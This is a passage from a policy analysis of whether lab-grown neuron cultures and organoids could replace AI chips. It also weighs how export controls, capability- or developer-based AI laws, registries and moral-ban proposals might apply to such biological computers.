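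WATTBA's *Vijftien computers met menselijke hersencellen werken samen en presteren beter dan één* (2026) reports that HIVE did better in its first tests than both a single CL1 and a common AI program, but describes these as preliminary results from the company itself. Thompson lists symbol recognition, navigation of a virtual character and a comparison with a DQN among the topics. If the DQN was as small as the one in the navigation study, beating it again would add little new evidence.

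It isn't surprising that 15 cultures beat one. Suppose each culture gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of 15 would then be right 79% of the time, even if no culture learned anything from the others. HIVE may do more, since its units can divide up a task. Comparing it with 15 unconnected CL1s whose answers a program combines would show whether it does.

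An experiment with organoids shows a similar gain. In *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*, Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025) moved a touch sensor across the 26 letters of the Braille alphabet, making 50 recordings of each. They turned the recordings into electrical pulses and sent these over the internet to organoids at FinalSpark. The system identified 61% of the letters correctly with one organoid and 83% with three, compared with about 4% for guessing.

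A conventional classifier, not the organoids, learned to recognise the Braille letters. It used the organoids' spike counts, and the organoids received no feedback on their answers. Using three organoids gave the classifier signals from 24 electrodes instead of eight. The pulses already contained information about the letters before they reached the tissue, so a classifier could also read them directly. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that the three organoids together coped better with noisy or missing data. This suggests that the tissue may do some useful filtering, but it doesn't mean that organoids can do the work of an AI chip.

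### What training a large model requires

The hybrid example in an earlier section included a language model with 150 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Chips train such a model by repeating a cycle. The model predicts the next token in many pieces of text, then the software measures the errors, uses backpropagation to calculate how much each parameter contributed to them, and changes every parameter slightly. If each cycle used 16 million tokens, training would take 625,000 cycles.

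The arithmetic has to be consistent because the corrections in each cycle are small, and large random errors would outweigh them. Chips round their numbers, often coarsely, but the same input gives nearly the same result each time. A neural culture can respond differently to the same stimulation from one minute to the next. Averaging its responses helps, but reducing random noise by a factor of ten takes about 100 repetitions.

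Backpropagation also requires the strength of every connection. Nobody can read these strengths from a living culture or set them individually. Researchers can only give feedback to the whole culture, or a region of it, and hope that the right synapses change. This was enough for a sensor with three values and an agent with three moves. No one has shown that it works for a task in which billions of connections each need a different correction.

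Developers also rely on copying the model. During training, many groups of chips hold identical copies, work on different data and combine their corrections. The software regularly saves the model, so developers lose hours of work instead of months when a chip breaks. After training, the company can install the same model on thousands of servers. A trained culture can't be copied this way. Zhou and colleagues could reuse their best stimulation settings on new cultures, but each new culture had to learn the task from scratch. Freezing doesn't solve this problem, because laboratories freeze neurons as loose cells, before they have formed a network.

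Memory speed is another large gap. At two bytes per parameter, the example model takes up 300 gigabytes. An H100's memory could transfer that amount in about 0.09 seconds. A CL1's spike recording would need about 18 days to produce as much data, and spikes aren't a readout of what the culture has learned.

Finally, large training runs can last for months. Cortical Labs promises that its neurons live for up to six months, and Liu and colleagues give about 100 days for FinalSpark's organoids under good conditions. Operators could replace cultures as they die, but the replacements would be untrained. Replacing them would also be a lot of work. On the central estimate in the previous section, about 260,000 CL1s would match one AI chip at the main export-control limit. If each culture lasted six months, staff would have to replace about 1,400 a day for every chip.

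Even a culture that survives can forget what it has learned. The *Pong* cultures didn't reliably keep what they had learned from one day to the next, so they couldn't be relied on to hold the results of a three-month training run. The navigation study tested learning only over five short episodes.

A future biological machine might learn without backpropagation or copies. To replace AI chips, it would still have to do something that people now use large AI models for, and no neural culture has come close.

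### The case that this could change

The best argument for using neurons is that they may need very little data to learn. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by about age 12, while the example model trained on roughly 100,000 times as many tokens. If cultures had even part of this advantage, developers could train useful systems with much less computing, especially for robots, which can't easily practise a task millions of times as a program can.

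The experiments so far give this argument only modest support. A flat layer of cells lacks the specialised regions that evolved in a child's brain. Algorithms have also improved since the standard DQN of 2015, and some newer programs match average human scores on Atari games after about two hours of play. A fair test of data efficiency would compare neurons with those programs.

Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs also argues that a neuron is far more complex than a transistor. He says in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* that a neuron can hold at least three interacting states, while a transistor is either on or off. The individual parts do differ in this way, but that proves little about the whole machine, because engineers can combine transistors to represent as many states as they like.

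Low power use is a more serious reason to think neural cultures could replace AI chips. At the central estimate, a CL1 would need about 5.6 billion neurons instead of 200,000, with no increase in power, to match the H100's operations per watt. The human brain shows that living neurons can be this efficient, but nobody has yet built a machine from them that is.

Fitting billions of neurons into one machine would almost certainly require three-dimensional tissue. The largest brain organoids are several millimetres across and contain millions of cells, so it would take hundreds or thousands of them. Organoids stay small because oxygen and nutrients don't get far into tissue without blood vessels. Lena Smirnova, who grows brain organoids at Johns Hopkins University, told Fierce Biotech that a three-dimensional model could probably do more than a flat one. But she said that to get beyond short-term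 memory, the tissue would need to be much larger, with layers, regions, immune cells and a way to get nutrients deep inside. Larger tissue is also harder to connect to, because electrodes on the surface reach a smaller share of the cells. Smirnova's colleague Thomas Hartung said that running a laptop on a brain is not going to happen.

Neurons might have an effect sooner by improving conventional AI. Researchers could study how cultures learn from so few attempts and use what they find to design better algorithms. Khajehnejad and colleagues give this as one reason for their comparison. A developer could also use a culture as a small part of a larger model. Nobody has shown that either approach improves a large AI model. A better algorithm from the first approach would still run on chips, and by making each chip more useful, it could increase demand for chips as easily as reduce it.

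### What would show that neurons were replacing chips?

Living neurons will have started to replace AI chips when a developer can use them to train or run a useful AI system with fewer chips. The count has to include the chips that run the encoder and decoder and any that simulate neurons during development. In the hybrid example, the simulated stage alone took 8 × 10^23 operations, so the living neurons would have to save more than that before they reduced the company's total computation.

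A convincing experiment would use a task for which companies now buy AI chips and compare the hybrid with the best conventional system of the same total cost. It would also test the hybrid with a small artificial network in place of the neurons, trained on the same data. If that version did as well, the neurons wouldn't be saving anything. The result would have to hold for newly grown cultures and in a second laboratory, and the trained cultures would have to keep their skills for at least several weeks.

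There would probably be signs before then, such as a task that a single culture can't learn but 15 can, and that 100 learn better still. Chips became important to AI partly because developers found that adding more of them improved results fairly predictably, and nobody has yet shown this for neurons. Cortical Labs could start to test it with its existing machines by publishing HIVE's scores with one, five, ten and fifteen units.

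## Could the rules be extended to biological computers, and would they work?

Governments could extend the rules to biological computers, but most ways of doing so would either burden drug research or depend on a measure of computing power that doesn't exist yet. Limits on AI chips work because very few companies can make the chips and anyone can look up how fast they are. But laboratories in many countries, including China, can already grow neurons, and no data sheet lists how much computing a culture does.

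The most worthwhile changes now are small. Export authorities could publish a note on which biological computers the old entry for "neural computers" covers, and governments could collect basic figures from the few companies that sell or run them.

### What makes chips governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make it feasible to govern AI through computing: chips are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and their supply chain is concentrated. The paper rates computing highly on all four, but none of the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

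Chips are detectable because AI developers need so many of them. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s that draws more than 25 megawatts, and satellites can photograph the buildings that house such clusters. A full rack of CL1s draws 800 to 1,000 watts, according to The Next Web, so it could run in almost any laboratory without attracting attention. Published power figures are also unreliable at this scale. The Next Web first reported the rack's consumption as that of a single unit, an error that had already appeared elsewhere, and later corrected its article.

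However, a rack of CL1s is hard to find partly because it does so little computing. On the central estimate used earlier, it would take about 260,000 CL1s to match one chip at the main export-control limit. Together they would draw 5.9 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Detection would become a problem only if biological computers became far more efficient. Inspectors could then look for large orders of nutrients and growth proteins, but drug laboratories buy the same supplies.

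Excludability means whoever holds the hardware can keep others from using it. Cortical Labs can refuse someone a login to its cloud service, just as a company that rents out chips can. Nobody can copy a trained culture, so it is even easier to protect than a trained AI model, whose weights a thief can copy.

It is much harder to stop people from growing their own neurons. Sastry and colleagues point out that data and algorithms are difficult to control once they are published, and the same is true of laboratory protocols. Stem cells also multiply. If they double every 30 hours, a million become a billion in less than two weeks. Even if only a fifth of those became usable neurons, they would fill 1,000 CL1s.

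The short life of cultures gives governments a little more leverage. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues write in *Microelectrode Arrays Technology for Brain-on-a-Chip Applications* (2026) that electrode arrays typically have to support cultures for 4 to 52 weeks. A customer who buys neurons from a supplier would have to keep reordering, and a government could cut off the supply. This would have little effect on a customer who has a stem-cell line and the skills to use it.

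Biological computers do worst on quantifiability. There is no accepted way to convert their activity into operations, and reports disagree even about the number of cells. Tech Times UK's *Singapore Unveils 20-Unit Biological Computer Rack Using About 16 Million Neurons* (2026) gives a count of about 16 million for the rack in Singapore, while Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) implies 4 million. A rule with a limit of 10 million neurons would cover the rack only if regulators accepted the higher count.

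The supply chain for electrode arrays looks concentrated. Zhao and colleagues name only a handful of commercial makers, including Multi Channel Systems in Germany, Axion BioSystems in the United States and Alpha MED Scientific in Japan. The main dense array they describe is a 26,400-electrode chip from MaxWell Biosystems in Switzerland. A few governments acting together could restrict all of these products.

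Few companies make these electrode chips because the market is small, and the chips aren't especially hard to make. Advanced AI chips depend on lithography machines that only ASML can build. By contrast, the electrodes on MaxWell's chip are 17.5 micrometres apart, and Zhao and colleagues describe the silicon processes behind such arrays as highly mature. Many chip factories could make the arrays if there were enough demand.

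### Would export limits hold China back?

China, the main target of the US chip controls, does its own research on biological computers. The best-known project is MetaBOC, which Tianjin University and the Southern University of Science and Technology announced in 2024. Xinhua's *Researchers develop brain-on-a-chip system, advancing brain-computer interfaces* (2024) reported that MetaBOC lets an organoid control robots that avoid obstacles, track targets and grasp objects. It added that the study had appeared in the journal *Brain*.

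The system may well have steered a robot, but the evidence is thin. South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create robot with brain made from human stem cells* describes a paper in *Brain*. That paper is about using ultrasound to help transplanted organoids grow and connect inside a living brain, and it does not demonstrate robot control. The widely shared picture of a robot with an organoid in its head shows a mock-up, according to the caption in Popular Science's *Lab-grown human brain tissue used to control robot*.

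Chinese work on electrode arrays is better documented. Zhao and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' microelectronics institute describe a 2025 chip from Southeast University in Nanjing with 24,576 electrodes spaced 18 micrometres apart. The chip has nearly as many electrodes as MaxWell's, at almost the same density, and can also map where neurons release dopamine.

A start-up in Shanghai, Naoji Xinyun (脑际芯云), is trying to turn such research into a business. *“大脑”请回话* (陈, 2026), an article in the newspaper China Youth Daily, reports that the company was less than a year old in November 2026 and grows organoids about two millimetres across. Each contains five million neurons, 25 times as many as a CL1, and the company connects it to a computer through 26,000 electrodes. The company's orders so far are mainly for drug testing. *MAIS*, a 2025 preprint about a system in which several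 organoids on dense arrays interact, lists the company's founder, Chen Haoman, and its chief scientist, Chen Xinyu, among its first authors.

The company's long-term idea is to combine enough organoids to reach about a trillion neurons, as many as in a dozen human brains. That would take 200,000 of its present organoids and 5.2 billion electrodes, at 26,000 per organoid. On the central estimate, a trillion neurons would provide only about as much computing as six H100s. The founders hope the tissue will instead provide information about how brains form goals, which they think AI lacks.

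An export limit would therefore do little to restrict the cells, but it could limit access to dense electrode arrays for a while. When stem-cell methods reached China in the 2000s, Ma Lixiang, now a professor at Fudan University, had to go abroad to learn how to culture the cells. Her own student now grows the start-up's organoids, according to 陈. The start-up's 26,000 electrodes are close to the 26,400 on MaxWell's chip, so the start-up may rely on a Swiss import. But the Southeast University chip suggests that China could soon make a replacement.

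Restricting arrays now could also speed up that replacement. Sastry and colleagues report a similar worry about AI chips, where some critics think the United States acted too early and should have kept China dependent on foreign suppliers for longer. Others reply that China was already working towards independence. The chip controls at least withheld something valuable in the meantime, whereas a control on arrays would withhold mostly laboratory equipment.

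### How long do measures of computing power last?

Any new limit needs a measure, and the United States has already had to change its measure for digital computers twice.

| In use | Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s to 2006 | Composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) | Many kinds of operation, including those on short numbers |
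| Since 2006 | Adjusted peak performance (APP), in weighted teraflops | 64-bit floating-point operations, weighted by type of processor |
| Since 2022, revised in 2023 | Total processing performance (TPP) | Operations multiplied by their bit length |

Officials at first kept raising the CTP limit as computers got faster. In an April 2006 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2006) said it was abandoning the formula because CTP was hard to calculate and no longer separated ordinary machines from the specialised supercomputers that mattered for national security. The formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors by then performed in bulk for sound and video, so it could overstate a machine's power for scientific work by a factor of two.

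APP leaves out the short numbers:

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × peak 64-bit operations per second, in trillions)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for others. BIS chose the weights to roughly match how well the two types performed on real tasks.

AI then made short numbers important again, because developers train AI models largely with the kind of arithmetic that officials had removed from the formula in 2006. An H100 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so its APP is about 20, or 60 if it counts as a vector processor. Both figures are below the current limit of 70, but the chip's TPP, which includes arithmetic on short numbers, is more than three times the main limit for AI chips.

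The first version of the AI chip control, issued in October 2022, covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. NVIDIA responded by selling versions of its chips with slower connections in China. In October 2023 BIS removed the connection speed criterion and added one for performance density.

Old measures also tend to stay in force. Entry 4A003 still uses APP, so the exporter of an AI server has to check two measures. BIS admitted in the 2006 rule that one procedure had kept a threshold of 500 MTOPS while the main limit rose several times, because officials had repeatedly overlooked it. The APP limit has risen from 0.75 to 70 weighted teraflops since 2006, a factor of 93.

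All these measures were for digital machines whose operations engineers understood completely. Before 2006, some people suggested counting a computer's processors. BIS rejected this and the other alternatives because they raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. Counting neurons would raise the same problems, and nobody knows what one neuron contributes.

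### A separate entry, as for quantum computers

Quantum computers don't fit the usual measures either, and the United States has given them their own entry, 4A906. A quantum computer works with qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. The entry combines the number of qubits with the error rate of a basic operation called C-NOT, which flips one qubit or leaves it alone depending on the state of another. The text in the eCFR has eight steps:

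| Qubits | The entry covers the machine if its average C-NOT error is at most |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | No error limit |

A quantum computer with 50 qubits needs a licence only if it makes at most one error in 10,000 operations, while one with 150 qubits needs a licence if it makes at most one in 1,000. The rule combines the two measures because a useful calculation needs both enough qubits and few enough errors.

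Several details of 4A906 would suit biological computers. The entry counts only qubits that are "fully controlled", "connected" and "working", so a manufacturer can ignore broken ones. Under a note, a machine can be covered without physically containing any qubits, because some designs create them from light while running. A similar note could cover a CL1 that crosses a border without cells. Other paragraphs cover specially designed qubit chips and control equipment, which correspond to electrode arrays and their electronics. The entry also leaves out a class of quantum computers called annealers, as a biological entry could leave out recording instruments.

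A biological version of the rule could use the number of neurons in place of the number of qubits. It would also need a minimum number of electrode channels, because customers can't use neurons that the electrodes don't reach. This minimum should count only channels that work at the same time. MaxWell's chip, for example, has 26,400 electrodes, but it records through 1,024 channels at once and has only 32 stimulation units.

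The counterpart of the error rate would be performance on a task. One way to put different tasks on a single scale is to ask how many operations the best conventional system needs in training to match the biological computer's result. This could be called its replacement compute. An entry might then look like this, with invented limits:

| Connected, working neurons | Channels | The entry covers the machine if its replacement compute is at least |
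|---|---|---|
| 100 million to under 1 billion | 10,000 or more | 10^25 operations |
| 1 billion to under 50 billion | 10,000 or more | 10^23 operations |
| 50 billion or more | 10,000 or more | No minimum |

The 10^25 and 10^23 limits come from EU rules on AI models. The central estimate is that 50 billion neurons would roughly match one chip at the main export-control limit, but that figure could be 100 times too high or too low.

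No known machine comes near these limits. A CL1 and the Shanghai start-up's organoid both have too few neurons and channels. Linking 1,000 CL1s would provide 200 million neurons and 60,000 channels, enough for the first row, but their performance would have to improve enormously. In the navigation study, a small conventional program needed at least 155,000 training operations to match the cultures, less than a billionth of a billionth of 10^25.

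The entry's scope would depend heavily on how it defined "connected." A drug company might test compounds on thousands of separate cultures, which together contain many neurons but don't form one computer. An entry that added up the neurons in all of them would cover ordinary drug screening. But Cortical Labs' HIVE system links cultures through software rather than synapses, and a definition that counted only synaptic connections would let a company avoid the limit by dividing its tissue among many boxes.

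Performance is an even weaker basis for a licence. A quantum computer's error rate is a property of the machine, and the manufacturer can measure it before shipping. But a biological computer's performance depends on the particular cell culture, the encoder and decoder, and the training. A CL1 without cells has no performance to measure, and the buyer's next culture may perform better or worse than the last.

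A manufacturer also can't predict a machine's performance by adding up the performance of its parts. Three organoids did much better than one at recognising Braille, but scientists aren't sure why, according to *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* (2026). Replacement compute would also fall whenever someone wrote a better conventional program, so the entry could stop covering a machine that hadn't changed.

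A new entry would also need partners. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so in 2024 the United States introduced its quantum controls outside the arrangement, alongside several like-minded countries. For biological computers, the essential partners would be Australia and Switzerland. An American entry alone would miss most of the machines Cortical Labs ships from Melbourne.

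### A note to the old entry

Clarifying 4A004.b, the existing entry for "neural computers", would be much easier. That entry probably covers a CL1, but the word "mimic" leaves some doubt. A single sentence could settle the question, such as "Neural computers include devices in which living neurons perform the computation."

But this sentence alone would make things worse, because entry 4A004.b has no performance limit, so exporters would need a licence to send even the smallest biological computer to many countries. A second sentence could prevent this: "4A004.b does not apply to such devices if they have fewer than 100 million connected neurons, or to equipment designed only to record from or stimulate tissue for research or drug testing." The number is again invented, but a rough one is enough, since the exclusion only has to separate today's machines from much larger ones.

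An exclusion by size avoids most of the trouble with measuring performance, because a company knows roughly how many cells it puts on a chip. A CL1 would be far below the limit even if someone had undercounted its neurons by a factor of 100. For an empty machine, the note could apply the limit to the largest culture the machine is designed to support. The exclusion for research equipment would need careful wording, because otherwise a company could sell a computer as a laboratory instrument.

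A formal change to the shared text would need the agreement of all Wassenaar members, which is hard to get at present. Each government could still publish its own interpretation. BIS could issue guidance, and Australia's Department of Defence could do the same for its list. The two might disagree, but exporters would know how each agency interprets its rules. This seems the best first step because it would remove that uncertainty with very little effort.

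### Rules on capability or on the developer

AI laws could be extended to biological computers more easily than export controls could, because they regulate what someone builds rather than what crosses a border. Sastry and colleagues describe training compute as only a rough proxy for a model's capabilities, and they expect that better ways to measure capabilities could lead to better-targeted policies.

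The EU can already designate a dangerous model without relying on its operation count. California, New York and Illinois could add a similar power to their laws. For example, a state agency might be able to designate a model that matches the most capable models on published tests. This would cover a hybrid of chips and neurons without anyone having to decide how many operations a neuron's activity counts as. It would also cover a conventional model that became very capable through better algorithms, which is a far more likely way for such a model to fall below the compute threshold. But a developer couldn't be sure before training whether the law would apply.

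Legislators could also regulate the developer, for example with a law that applies to every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, whatever hardware it uses. Companies would know in advance whether they were covered, and they couldn't avoid the law by moving part of their training to neurons. Cortical Labs would presumably be far below the threshold.

But a spending limit fails in the case where neurons would matter most. If neuron cultures ever made it cheap to train a powerful system, a small company could do it without coming under the law. A capability rule would still apply to that company, so the two approaches work better together.

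A customs officer could not use either approach to decide whether to stop a shipment. Export authorities would still have to rely on the control list and what they know about the buyer.

### Watching without regulating

Governments could also simply keep track of the technology. Sastry and colleagues call this visibility and treat it as a benefit of compute governance in itself. For AI chips, they discuss a chip registry and reports from cloud companies about large customers. For biological computers, a short yearly questionnaire to a few companies and laboratories would be enough.

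It would be useful to know how many machines the company operates and how many it can link into one system. It would also be useful to know how many neurons its largest culture has, how many channels it can use at once, and how long trained cultures keep what they have learned. The most important question is whether results improve steadily as the company adds cultures. Steady improvement would be the best early warning, because it would give companies a reason to build much larger systems.

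BIS could start with a public request for comments, as it did for brain-computer interfaces in 2021. A voluntary scheme might be enough at first, since young companies often want attention for their results. It would miss secret military work and probably most of what happens in China, although Chinese researchers also publish a good deal. A questionnaire would also gather trade secrets in one place, which Sastry and colleagues warn can attract spies. A government could reduce that risk by asking for ranges instead of exact figures and not asking about laboratory methods.

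### Is it too early for limits?

Drug researchers would bear much of the burden of an early control, especially one on electrode arrays. Laboratories use these arrays to test epilepsy drugs, screen chemicals for harm to the nervous system and study diseases such as Alzheimer's. Zhao and colleagues call the simpler arrays the "gold standard" for testing whether substances are toxic to neurons outside the body. Researchers use three-dimensional arrays for organoid models of conditions such as Rett syndrome, a severe developmental disorder.

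Licensing delays would be a particular problem for living cultures. Cortical Labs promises to keep its neurons alive for six months, and a two-month wait for a licence would use up a third of that time. The buyer could grow new cells, but a trained culture would be lost. The paperwork would also be a greater burden for a small manufacturer than for NVIDIA.

These drawbacks have to be weighed against a present risk to compute governance that is close to zero. Together, the roughly 140 CL1s at the two sites in Melbourne and Singapore have, on the central estimate, about a two-thousandth of the computing power of one chip at the export-control limit.

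Supporters of early rules reply that governments find it much easier to act before an industry grows. There are now few companies to consult, few machines to count and little money at stake. Once data centre operators have invested heavily, they will lobby against limits, and their customers will depend on the service. It would also cost companies much less to build in record-keeping and usage logs now than to change thousands of installed machines later.

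This is a good argument for definitions and record-keeping, but a weak one for numerical limits. Entry 4A004.b shows the risk of regulating very early, since a medical school may now need a licence for a machine that performs poorly at simple games.

The quantum entry is the best counterexample, since governments adopted it before quantum computers were of much practical use. But they were concerned about a specific danger, that a large enough quantum computer could break widely used encryption. Engineers also already measured progress by the number of qubits and the error rate. Neural cultures have neither a known dangerous use that requires a certain size nor an agreed measure of progress. If one of these appeared, the case for a separate entry would be much stronger. Until then, any limit should at least have an expiry date, so that officials have to review it.

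### Calls for a ban on moral grounds

Some campaigners want to ban the commercial use of human neurons for computing, or pause it until governments write rules. They worry that the tissue might become able to feel. They argue that human brain cells are the only material we know can support conscious experience, and that customers will pay for larger and more capable tissue. Like supporters of early compute rules, they say it is easier to prevent an industry than to reform one, and they point to factory farming as a warning. They generally accept that today's cultures probably feel nothing, and they would let regulated research continue.

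This argument doesn't depend on how much useful computing neurons do. A large organoid with a brain-like structure might deserve protection even if it couldn't play *Pong*, while a flat culture that became excellent at recognising images might feel nothing. A rule to protect sentient tissue would therefore have to be based on the tissue's size, structure and activity, and perhaps on signs of distress, rather than on replacement compute.

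A ban on commercial use that exempted research would still let a military laboratory build a powerful biological computer, so it would be a poor tool for compute governance. A compute limit would let a company keep any amount of possibly sentient tissue as long as the tissue's computing power stayed below the limit. Legislators worried about both computing power and sentience would need two separate rules.
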